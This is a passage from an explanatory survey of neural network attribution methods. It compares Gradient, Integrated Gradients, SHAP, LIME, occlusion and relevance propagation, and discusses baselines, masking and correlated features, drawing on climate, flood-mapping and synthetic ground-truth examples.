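The slope and the contribution can have different signs even for a straight line, if the feature is below its baseline. The function 3x has a slope of +3 everywhere, but at x = −1 its contribution relative to a baseline of zero is −3. Climate scientists often use anomalies (departures from the average) as inputs, and these are negative about half the time. On one map of sea surface temperature from Mamalakis and colleagues, Gradient is negative over the eastern tropical Pacific, although the known contributions there are positive.

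Sundararajan and colleagues treat such results as a defect of Gradient. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, Gradient gives a score of 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. They propose as an axiom that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. This is a sensible requirement for a method that measures contributions. But Gradient measures the effect of small changes, which is zero at x = 2, so its score is a defect only if the user wants contributions.

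### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight methods into a single framework. Each method fits a simple model g to the network f on a set of altered copies of the input, called a neighbourhood. The explanation is the g that minimises the average loss, a measure of the mismatch between g and f. The framework requires that the loss be zero only if g matches f throughout the neighbourhood, or matches it up to a constant if the loss compares slopes.

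For all eight methods the simple model is linear and its weights are the scores. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the linear model has to match:

| Method | How the copies differ from the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous features) | Random noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
| Gradient | Random noise added, shrinking towards nothing | Slopes |
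| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Input×Gradient | Whole input multiplied by a random number ever closer to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features masked at random, with more weight on copies near the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features masked at random, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature masked at a time | Falls in output |

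SmoothGrad calculates the mean of the network's slopes at many noisy copies of the input. A linear model has only one slope per feature, and this mean is the best match because it has the smallest average squared distance from the network's slopes. For Integrated Gradients, the slope to match is how fast the output changes with the multiplier. That slope includes a factor of xᵢ, so the best match is xᵢ times the mean slope, which is the Integrated Gradients formula with a zero baseline.

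Han and colleagues checked the framework on tabular data about life expectancy and home loans. For 100 life expectancy predictions by a neural network, seven standard methods gave nearly the same scores as their counterparts in the framework. The methods' explanations also fell into two clusters, with Gradient and SmoothGrad in one and LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient in the other. These clusters match the division between sensitivity and contribution. Local approximation therefore seems to be a way to calculate either quantity, and LIME with on/off masks belongs with the contribution methods.

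### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can fit the network closely in every neighbourhood unless the network is as simple as the explanation. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs. If an explanation fits the network closely in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

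The proof starts with the input, among all possible inputs, where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d, because no simple model can keep its largest error over all inputs below d. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to this one. It includes both endpoints, so the largest error in it is also at least d.

The function h(x) = x(3 − x) illustrates this for inputs from 0 to 3. The line that touches the curve at x = 2 is 4 − x, and its error is (x − 2)². This error is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of x = 2, but reaches 4 at x = 0. The line from the baseline through the same point is x, which has no error at x = 0 or x = 2 but is wrong by 3 at x = 3. No straight line can keep its error below 1.125 over the whole range, so d = 1.125, and the errors of both lines exceed d somewhere.

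The theorem shows that we can't identify the best explanation without first specifying which changes to the input matter. It is weaker than its name may suggest, because the second neighbourhood can stretch as far as necessary, including to inputs that nobody cares about. It doesn't show that any two methods in the table must disagree, or that no explanation can serve all of a particular user's purposes. If the network is nearly linear, d is close to zero and the theorem implies almost nothing.

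### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a criterion for choosing between methods, called model recovery. If the network is itself a simple model of the same kind as the explanation, the method should return that model exactly. For a linear function with weights wᵢ and continuous features, Gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet the criterion because they return wᵢ, while the other five methods fail because they return wᵢxᵢ. Experiments with linear regression on the life expectancy data gave the same result.

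Masking can also miss the effect of a continuous feature. If a network computes sin(πx) and the input is x = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is kept or set to zero. A method that tests only these two values of x can't detect that the output changes between them.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend Gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for binary ones. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, such as a count.

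The advice for binary features is convincing, but the advice for continuous features assumes an answer to the question that divides the methods. Under model recovery, the correct scores in the investment example are the weights, 1.05 and 10, rather than the dollar contributions, $105,000 and $10,000. Someone who asks where the money came from wants the dollar amounts, and can recover the weights by dividing those amounts by the sums invested. Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss would let Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient pass. But the change removes the multiplication by the input, which turns Input×Gradient into Gradient and means that neither method would still measure contributions.

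Another of their experiments supports this reading. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest, expecting the output to change little if the ranking was good. The five contribution methods did best when they set the features to zero, but Gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

### Methods outside the framework

Han and colleagues exclude several popular methods from their framework because earlier theoretical work found that these methods can produce explanations that don't depend on the model. The excluded methods are Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, which alter the rules for passing gradients back through a network, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, which make heatmaps for image networks.

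They exclude DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards layer by layer, because these methods can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs for every input. Such scores can't describe only the decision strategy, which the two networks share. However, Ancona and colleagues prove that one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation equals Input×Gradient in networks built from ReLUs, standard components that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In that case the scores depend only on the function the network computes, so the exclusion seems too broad.

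Methods that return only the size of a slope are also excluded, because they could never recover a negative weight.

### When two explanations contradict each other

Han and colleagues conclude that methods disagree because they approximate the network in different neighbourhoods with different losses. Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that when methods use different baselines, paths or ways of masking, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. If so, methods that appear to disagree often do not contradict each other.

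*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as a constraint on which function the network could be computing. Before seeing the explanation, a user knows only that the function gives the observed output. Afterwards, the user can rule out every function that would have produced a different explanation. Two correctly calculated explanations cannot contradict each other in this sense, because the network's own function satisfies both. For example, a slope of −1 and a contribution of +2 are compatible because the function x(3 − x) has both at x = 2.

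But the two scores rule out some functions. They show that the network's output does not always move in the same direction as x increases, because it rises by 2 between x = 0 and x = 2 but has a slope of −1 at x = 2. Similarly, if a feature is above its baseline and Gradient and Integrated Gradients give it opposite signs, the slope must change sign somewhere on the line between the baseline and the input. Neither score alone would show this. Sarpong and Commey's principle is therefore too strong. A user who knows what each method calculates can learn something about the model from a disagreement, even when the methods made different choices.

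Some disagreements do arise from errors, though. The contribution of x to h(2) from a baseline of zero can only be +2, because there is no other feature to share it with. Input×Gradient gives −2, which is correct as value times slope but wrong as a contribution. Saying that it answers a different question would excuse a bad approximation.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley are a harder case because they divide the same 4 units of a²b from the same baseline, and no further measurement of the function could show which division is right. The claim that a and b contributed equally is true only under Shapley's rule, so it isn't a fact about the network unless the rule is specified.

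The idea that methods answer different questions is least convincing for LIME. Suppose each masked feature multiplies a copy's weight by q. For a²b, both of LIME's scores are then 4/(1 + q), which can be anything from 2, the Shapley score, to nearly 4, the Occlusion score. Each value is correct for its own q, but hardly any users have a question that determines q. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choice of weights as heuristic. When two settings of LIME disagree, it is more honest to say that the score depends on an arbitrary choice than to say that the settings answer different questions.

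The best linear fit may also be a poor one. With q = 1/2, LIME's linear model predicts −1.78 for the fully masked copy of a²b, where the true output is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the network is very non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest showing users an estimate of how good the fit is. This helps when explanations disagree, because a user has more reason to trust one that fits its own neighbourhood well.

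The type of feature sometimes determines which question to ask. The bankruptcy on which two explanations of a loan decision disagreed is either on the applicant's record or not, so the useful comparison is between the model's output with it and without it. Occlusion makes that comparison, while Gradient gives a slope, which describes what would happen if the applicant had slightly more than one bankruptcy. If the two methods disagree about the sign of the effect, the applicant should go by Occlusion. For a sea surface temperature, either question can be useful, because the ocean can become slightly warmer or return to its average, and a scientist may want to know the effect of either change.

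## Baselines, masking and correlated inputs

Even a single method can give conflicting explanations of one prediction if the baseline changes. For example, the function f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 11 at the input (1, 4). With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes 8, so x₂ is the more important feature. With a baseline of (0, 5), x₁ still contributes 3, but x₂ contributes −2 because its value is one below the baseline, so it lowered the output.

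Both answers are complete, since the output is 11 above its value at (0, 0) and 1 above its value at (0, 5). The sensitivities are 3 and 2 whatever the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects only the contributions. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, use a linear model like this one to argue that determining a feature's contribution requires choosing a baseline, however simple the model.

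### Four baselines for one climate prediction

Mamalakis and colleagues demonstrated this with 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. Their network receives a 10,512-point map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. The averaging largely cancels natural swings such as El Niño, so the network has to pick out the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. It is small, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons, and its average error on ten simulations kept for testing was about 0.07°C.

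For one map of the year 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. The researchers explained this prediction relative to four baselines, using Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of contributions | Where contributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every point | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
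| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Map of 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Each baseline corresponds to a different question. The contributions from the 1850–1880 baseline explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 14.1°C, which is roughly to say which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century. Those from the 2025 baseline explain which regions made 2022 slightly cooler than 2025, and those from the 2070–2100 baseline do the same for the end of the century. The Himalayas matter a lot when the baseline is 1850–1880 but not when it is zero, while the reverse is true for much of the deep tropics. A scientist who tried only the zero baseline could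 easily conclude that the network makes little use of the Himalayas.

The comparisons between years also show that the high latitudes contributed almost nothing to the prediction, although they warmed strongly after 1850–1880. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much naturally to be a reliable sign of global warming. Similarly, the attribution maps do not highlight the strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific on the 2025 map, which suggests that the network has learned not to rely on natural variability.

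Their interpretation of the zero baseline is less convincing. They take the high scores in the tropics and subtropics as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored there keeps the planet above 0°C. But no training map had zeros everywhere, and tropical temperatures are far above 0°C, so they contribute more for any given weight. If someone rewrote the same network to accept kelvins, a baseline of zero would mean absolute zero and the map of scores would change.

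Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, probably because the network is nearly linear. If the researchers had used 1850–1880 for one method and zero for the other, they would have seen a large disagreement caused only by the difference in baselines. They say that geoscientists who used attribution methods typically didn't discuss the baseline.

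### Baselines that nobody chose

Some methods have a built-in baseline. Input×Gradient always uses zero, which, as Higgs and colleagues point out, is the climatological average when the inputs are standardised anomalies. That is often a sensible reference, but it means a feature at exactly its average value gets a score of zero, even though an average tropical Pacific temperature could be important to someone asking why the network didn't predict what it would in an El Niño year.

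Black pixels in an image have the same problem when the baseline is black. For classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that favours no class. Mamalakis and colleagues think one such baseline should be enough, because the classes are already the alternatives a user wants to compare.

The choice of baseline still matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs with ResNet-18, using a quality score where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The score of the paper's own method varied by only 0.03 across the same baselines, so some methods depend on the baseline much more than others.

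Another option is Expected Gradients, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from a set of reference inputs, usually the dataset. For 3x₁ + 2x₂, averaging over the two baselines above gives contributions of 3 and 3. The result no longer depends on a single baseline, but the user still has to choose which inputs to average over. The paper cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zero, but many users outside that setting have no such obvious comparison.

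### What replaces a masked feature

Masking also requires choosing a replacement for the masked input. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) compared five replacements on a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images by labelling each pixel as water or background. They used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods.

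A patch's score is the average drop in the probability of water, after masking the patch, across the rest of the area that the network had labelled as water. A positive score means the patch helped the network recognise water elsewhere, while a negative score means the probability rose when the patch was masked.

| Replacement | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the radar channel | Mostly positive scores, higher on background than on water |
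| Mean value of background pixels | Signs vary from scene to scene |
| Random constant based on nearby pixels | Similar to the background mean, but patchier |
| Patch from another image | Similar to the background mean, with more contrast between water and background |
| The same pixels, shuffled | High scores along the water's edge |

The three results are similar because most of the dataset is background, so a random value or patch usually looks like background too.

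Water looks dark in radar images, so the lowest pixel value is a poor way to represent missing information. Masking dry land with that value adds a false pond to the image. Schlegel and Hänsch note that any masking destroys one signal and creates another, and the score measures the effect of both.

The choice of replacement can even reverse the signs of the scores. In one group of scenes, mostly with wide rivers, replacing patches with the background mean gave positive scores to water and negative scores to background, while shuffling their pixels did the reverse, even though the network, images and patch size were the same. Replacing water with background removes evidence of water, whereas shuffling a patch of open water keeps its pixel values and changes only their arrangement. The two maps are compatible, but a user who saw only one could misjudge whether water helps the network.

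Schlegel and Hänsch also emphasise that signs differed between groups of scenes under the same replacement. This is less informative, because they identified the groups from seven properties of each image, four of which were averages and spreads of the scores themselves.

Patch size also matters. The researchers used patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide. The largest each covered a sixteenth of the image and had the largest effects, but if one contains both a river and its banks, its single score can't be divided between them. Small patches gave more detailed maps but much weaker scores.

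Schlegel and Hänsch tested whether the network relied on the high-scoring regions by deleting regions in order of score and measuring how well the predicted water still overlapped the labelled water, with 1 being perfect overlap. With the ranking from the lowest-value replacement, the overlap stayed near 0.8 at first and dropped sharply only after they had deleted 60% to 95% of the regions, depending on the scene. The background mean did much better in the two groups of scenes where it ranked water first. The overlap there fell to about 0.3 within the first 10% or 30% of deletions.

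The lowest-value maps therefore seem to be the least faithful. But a deleted region also has to be filled with something, and a different filling might have favoured a different map. The researchers filled deleted water with the average background value and deleted background with the average water value, after finding that random noise made the network detect water wherever they added it.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

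Correlated features make masking harder, because a realistic replacement for one feature depends on the values of the others. The two main versions of Shapley values handle this differently. Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values draw the absent features from their overall distribution, ignoring the features that are present. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values draw them from their distribution given the present features' actual values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two generally agree only if the features are independent.

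Suppose a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the expected outputs are:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ is present without x₁. When x₂ is 1, x₁ is 0.8 on average, and the conditional version uses this information.

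In the interventional version, x₁ adds 1 whichever feature joins first and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it joins first but only 0.2 if x₂ is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The other feature, x₂, adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if x₁ is already present, so its value is 0.4 even though the network never uses it.

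This is the main argument for interventional values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional values can mislead when features are highly correlated. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model that could be using either body mass index or weight. Interventional values can distinguish the two, which helps with debugging, while conditional values tend to spread credit over both. In the credit-risk experiment by Chen and colleagues, interventional values were also more useful for working out how to change the model's prediction.

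The main argument for conditional Shapley values is that computing interventional ones involves running the network on inputs that could never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these artificial inputs for two correlated features. Many lie well outside the training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

Interventional and conditional scores can differ greatly when inputs are correlated. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the network computes x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)³. On every real input it returns exactly x₁, so the cubed term does not affect its training error. At (1, 1), the interventional scores are 5 and −4, while the conditional scores are 0.5 and 0.5. The interventional scores correctly describe how the function responds when the features differ, but a scientist would probably misread them as showing that x₂ lowers the network's predictions on real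 data.

Conditional values can also help researchers find relevant features. Chen and colleagues trained a sparse model (one that gives most features a weight of zero) on gene activity data and found that conditional values identified more of the relevant genes than interventional values did. A sparse model may use only one of several correlated genes, and conditional values give the others some credit. But interventional values also identified more of the relevant genes when the researchers switched to a model that spread its weights over correlated genes. So the advantage of conditional values came from correlations in the data that the sparse model mostly didn't use.

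*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated, which is another possible source of error. The approximation doesn't necessarily make the results less repeatable, though. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports repeated calculations on fixed models for 79 cases in a diabetes dataset with eight features. Two runs gave the same top three features 83.9% of the time with conditional values and 77.0% of the time with interventional ones.

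Users may not be much help in choosing between the versions. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated one variant highest for clarity, although it draws every absent feature independently and so creates even more unrealistic inputs than the usual interventional version.

Interventional values are better than conditional values for learning a network's decision strategy because, when calculated exactly, they give a score of zero to any feature the network ignores. They should come with a check on how much of each score depends on inputs unlike any in the data. Conditional values describe the network and the data together, so a score of 0.4 for x₂ can't show that the network uses x₂.

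### Correlated points on a map

Weather and climate maps are an extreme case of correlated input because neighbouring grid points have such similar values. An analyst can drop redundant columns from a table, but dropping grid points from a map would remove some of the spatial pattern the network needs. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured how much correlation affects explanations. They used artificial maps of sea surface temperature for which they knew each grid point's correct contribution.

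Each map gave the temperature at 460 ocean points, with correlations copied from real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of 460 terms, one per point, so each term was that point's contribution. To strengthen the correlations, the researchers repeatedly blended the observed correlation matrix with one in which all points rise and fall together. This gave nine datasets, from weakly to very strongly correlated. They trained ten networks on each, differing only in their random starting weights, and repeated this for four training-set sizes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 maps, for a total of 360 networks.

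With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average match between the explanations and the known contributions. The average even improved at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier. But the matches became much more variable, with a sharp increase from the sixth dataset onwards, so some were close and others poor. With 1,000,000 training maps, nearly all the explanations matched closely at every level of correlation. Input×Gradient and SHAP gave similar results.

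The extra variation could have arisen because the attribution methods became less faithful or because the networks learned different functions. Krell and colleagues favour the second possibility, because two measures of faithfulness, which compare the scores with the effect of altering the input, did not generally get worse as correlation increased. If they are right, the poorly matching explanations may still be faithful, since equally accurate networks can use different correlated inputs.

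Grouping the points into squares helped considerably, with most of the improvement coming from the step from single points to two-by-two squares. If a network uses a point next to the one in the designed function, the scores at both points are wrong, but the errors cancel if both points are in the same square.

The researchers computed scores for squares in two ways, by applying SHAP to whole squares and by adding up the SHAP scores of single points. The results were nearly identical, which they take as further evidence that correlation had not distorted SHAP. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two methods would also agree if the network had learned a function that adds up a separate effect for each point. In such a function, masking a square changes the output by the sum of its points' contributions, however correlated the points are.

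Real networks may behave differently. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examines FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, and finds that its explanations depend strongly on how the grid points are grouped. According to Krell and colleagues, different groupings could even give opposite descriptions of the model. They recommend comparing several groupings, because where these agree and disagree can show the spatial scale of the patterns the network has learned.

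### Regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* groups the data instead of the features. Its algorithm takes two kinds of explanation and divides the input space into regions where they agree. It builds a decision tree, trying many splits of the data on each feature and keeping the one that reduces the disagreement most.

The paper illustrates this with the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ varies randomly around X₃. With marginal masking, X₄ alone has an effect of 2x₄. Conditional masking adds the expected value of X₃ given X₄. When X₄ is 1, that value is about 0.76, so the two scores are 2 and 2.76. If the algorithm splits the data by X₃, X₃ is constant within each half, so X₄ provides no information about it and the two kinds of masking agree.

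The same approach works for interactions. Over the whole dataset, the effect of X₁ averages to zero, because it is 3x₁ when X₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when X₂ is −1. Splitting the data by X₂ separates the two cases.

The researchers tested the algorithm on hourly bicycle rentals, with ten features describing the time and the weather. One of its splits separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The table shows how much disagreement remained for a neural network on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. Three levels of splits allow up to eight regions.

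| Explanations compared | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local effects with and without interactions | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Local effects with conditional and marginal masking | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Global importance with conditional and marginal masking | 21% | 9% | 2% |

These reductions are large, but some of the drop for the local effects is probably automatic. The algorithm measures contributions relative to the average within a region, so the contributions tend to shrink as the regions do. In a region containing a single case, every contribution would be zero and all the methods would agree perfectly.

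Splitting also changes the baseline. In a region of working-day mornings, the contributions for 8 a.m. on a Tuesday explain why rentals differed from those on other working-day mornings, rather than from the average hour of the year. That comparison may well be more useful, but the user should know that it results from the algorithm's split.

The approach works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Smooth changes can require splitting the data into so many regions that the result is hard to interpret. The paper applies the approach only to tabular data, and a few simple splits are unlikely to make the methods agree on a temperature map with thousands of correlated points.

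## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Nobody can look up the correct attribution map for a real weather forecast, but researchers can design an artificial problem whose correct map follows from the design. Mamalakis and colleagues did this for climate science by calculating the quantity to predict as a sum of separate effects:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

Each Cᵢ depends on a single feature and can have any shape. If Cᵢ(0) = 0, feature i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a baseline of zero. For example, with y = x₁² + 3x₂, the contributions at the input (2, −1) are 4 and −3, and these values are the ground-truth explanation. Researchers train a network on the data, explain its predictions, and compare those explanations with the true ones.

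The methods also agree on how to share credit in a sum. Changing x₁ has the same effect on y whatever the value of x₂, so the Shapley calculation gives each feature the same credit in whatever order the features are added. Occlusion removes one term of the sum, and Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of Cᵢ between 0 and xᵢ. If a network computed the sum perfectly, all three methods would return Cᵢ(xᵢ), whereas they gave three different answers for a²b.

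### Sea surface temperatures

Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea surface temperature anomalies at 458 grid points, with correlations between the points copied from observations. Each Cᵢ was made of straight segments with random slopes that were similar at neighbouring points. The slope could change at zero, so warm and cold anomalies could have different effects, as El Niño and La Niña do on rainfall outside the tropics.

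They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variance. For each of these predictions, they calculated the correlation between the true explanation map and each method's map.

Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Input×Gradient all had average correlations of about 0.8, while Gradient and SmoothGrad averaged almost zero. On one map, the correlation was 0.82 for Occlusion and −0.08 for Gradient.

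The low scores aren't evidence against Gradient and SmoothGrad, because these methods estimate sensitivities and the true maps consist of contributions. Even perfect slopes would score close to zero, since they tend to match the sign of the contribution for warm anomalies but not for cold ones. The design also determines the correct slopes, so the researchers could have tested Gradient against them, but they don't report doing so.

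Integrated Gradients and Occlusion would score 1 on the designed function itself, apart from small numerical errors, so their average of 0.8 must come from a difference between that function and the network. A network can apparently account for 99% of the variance and still spread the contributions over correlated points rather differently than the function does.

In the same study, the researchers also fitted a linear regression, which accounted for only 65% of the variance in the data, and explained it with Input×Gradient. Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model, but the average correlation with the true maps was still only about 0.55, so perfect explanations of a poor model scored low on the test.

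### Circles and squares

The test with circles and squares, in which twelve methods disagreed about one correct prediction, was designed for convolutional networks. These networks scan an image for local patterns and are the usual choice for pictures and maps. Mamalakis and colleagues generated 500,000 images of 65 by 65 pixels, with a value of 1 for pixels in a shape and 0 elsewhere. The shapes varied randomly in number, size and position, and did not overlap. The network had to classify each image by whether circles or squares covered more pixels.

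The network had three pairs of convolutional and pooling layers followed by three fully connected layers. After training on 450,000 images, it classified just over 99% of the remaining 50,000 correctly.

To get the true map, the researchers gave each pixel in a square a value of +1 and each pixel in a circle a value of −1. The sum of these values is the area of the squares minus the area of the circles, and its sign determines the class. If the network outputs "squares", the square pixels count in favour of that output and the circle pixels count against it. If it outputs "circles", the signs are reversed. The baseline is a blank image.

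They looked closely at two images, each with two squares and one circle. In one, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180. In the other, the squares covered 255 and the circle 342. The network classified both correctly. The table shows how well the contribution methods did (LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation).

| Method | Typical map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | Smooth, with the right signs | 0.8–0.9 |
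| LRP, composite rule with flat lowest layers | Similar but coarser | About 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient, LRP with the z rule, Deep SHAP | Mostly the right signs, but noisy | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | Credits the winning shapes, but often the losing ones too | About 0.4 |
| LRP with the α1β0 rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition | All shapes positive | 0.1–0.2 |

The composite rule also did best, and α1β0 worst, when the researchers repeated the comparison on many images.

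Gradient was also noisy, but it mostly gave the shapes the expected signs. SmoothGrad, which is meant to reduce noise, produced mostly negative scores for the image with more square pixels and mostly positive scores for the other. It averages slopes over copies of the image with added noise, and here the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the difference between a shape and the background. The shapes were barely visible in those copies, which may explain the odd result.

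The correlations for α1β0 are low almost entirely because of the signs. A map that outlined every shape perfectly but gave them all positive values would have a correlation of 0.19 with the true map for the first image and 0.14 for the second. Someone who wanted to know only which parts of the image the network used might therefore find the α1β0 map very good.

### How relevance propagation loses signs

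Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP. The method starts with the network's output, before any conversion to a probability, and passes this amount, called relevance, back through the layers until it reaches the features. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Let xᵢ be the activity of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ the signal that i sends to j. The z rule divides the relevance in proportion to these signals:

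Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The α1β0 rule does the same but uses only the positive signals:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ equals zᵢⱼ if the signal is positive and 0 otherwise.

α1β0 provably loses signs. The fraction in its formula is never negative, so it can't change the sign of the relevance passed down from one layer to the next. The process starts from a single number, the output, so every score on the map either has the output's sign or is zero. Mamalakis and colleagues saw this with both positive and negative outputs. When they asked why the network had rejected "squares" for the second image, the output for that class was negative, and α1β0 gave negative scores to all three shapes.

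This doesn't yet explain why evidence against the answer gets any credit, since the rule ignores negative signals. Suppose a small network has two inputs, the amount of square, s = 3, and the amount of circle, c = 2. One hidden neuron responds to both shapes, h₁ = s + c = 5, and another responds only to circles, h₂ = c = 2. The output is h₁ − 2h₂ = s − c = 1, so the true contributions are 3 from the square and −2 from the circle.

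| Rule | Relevance of h₁ | Relevance of h₂ | Score of s | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z in both layers | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 |
| α1β0 in both layers | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| z in the upper layer, α1β0 in the lower | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

The α1β0 rule drops h₂, the only neuron that counts against the answer, and then divides h₁'s relevance between the two inputs. The circle gets a positive score because it helps activate a general shape detector.

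A different network could compute s − c with one neuron for squares and another for circles. Its outputs would be identical, but α1β0 would give scores of 1 and 0 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Han and colleagues left relevance propagation out of their framework because its scores depend on the network's wiring in this way. This dependence may be why Mamalakis and colleagues found no mixing of signs when they applied α1β0 to a linear model, which has no hidden neurons.

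The last row of the table is an example of the composite rule. It uses the z rule in the fully connected layers near the output, which combine evidence for and against a class, and α1β0 in the convolutional layers below. Relevance can become negative in the fully connected layers, and it keeps its sign as it passes back through the convolutional layers. The composite rule isn't guaranteed to work, because the convolutional layers still ignore negative signals.

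Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, tested the composite rule on photographs. For a picture of a cat and a dog, α1β0 highlighted much the same areas whether they explained the network's output for the cat or for the dog, whereas the composite rule's maps differed. The composite rule also placed more of the positive relevance inside the box people had drawn around the named object. They assumed that the network relied mainly on the object, and supported this by showing that the network's output fell more when they masked the object than when they masked everything else.

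The composite rule leaves some choices open about which rule to use in which layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests several combinations, including one that omits α1β0 from only the last three layers and another that omits it from all fully connected layers. The lowest layers can also use a flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, whatever their values. This makes the map coarser, which can help a user who wants only the general region.

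### Noisy slopes in deep networks

The z rule keeps the signs but produces noisier maps. If a neuron receives signals of +10 and −9.9, they add up to 0.1. To pass down a relevance of 1, the z rule has to assign +100 to one input and −99 to the other, while α1β0 assigns 1 and 0. (Another version, the ε rule, adds a small number to the denominator to limit this effect.)

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of the noise to gradient shattering, the tendency of slopes in deep networks to vary almost at random. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) explain how this happens in ReLU networks. The slope at an input is a sum over all the paths of active neurons from the input to the output. They assume that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that two typical inputs both activate a quarter of them, so half of the neurons active for one input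 are also active for the other. Over L layers, the share of common paths and the correlation between the slopes at the two inputs both fall to 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

The correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, in networks with suitably scaled skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine how noisy a map will be.

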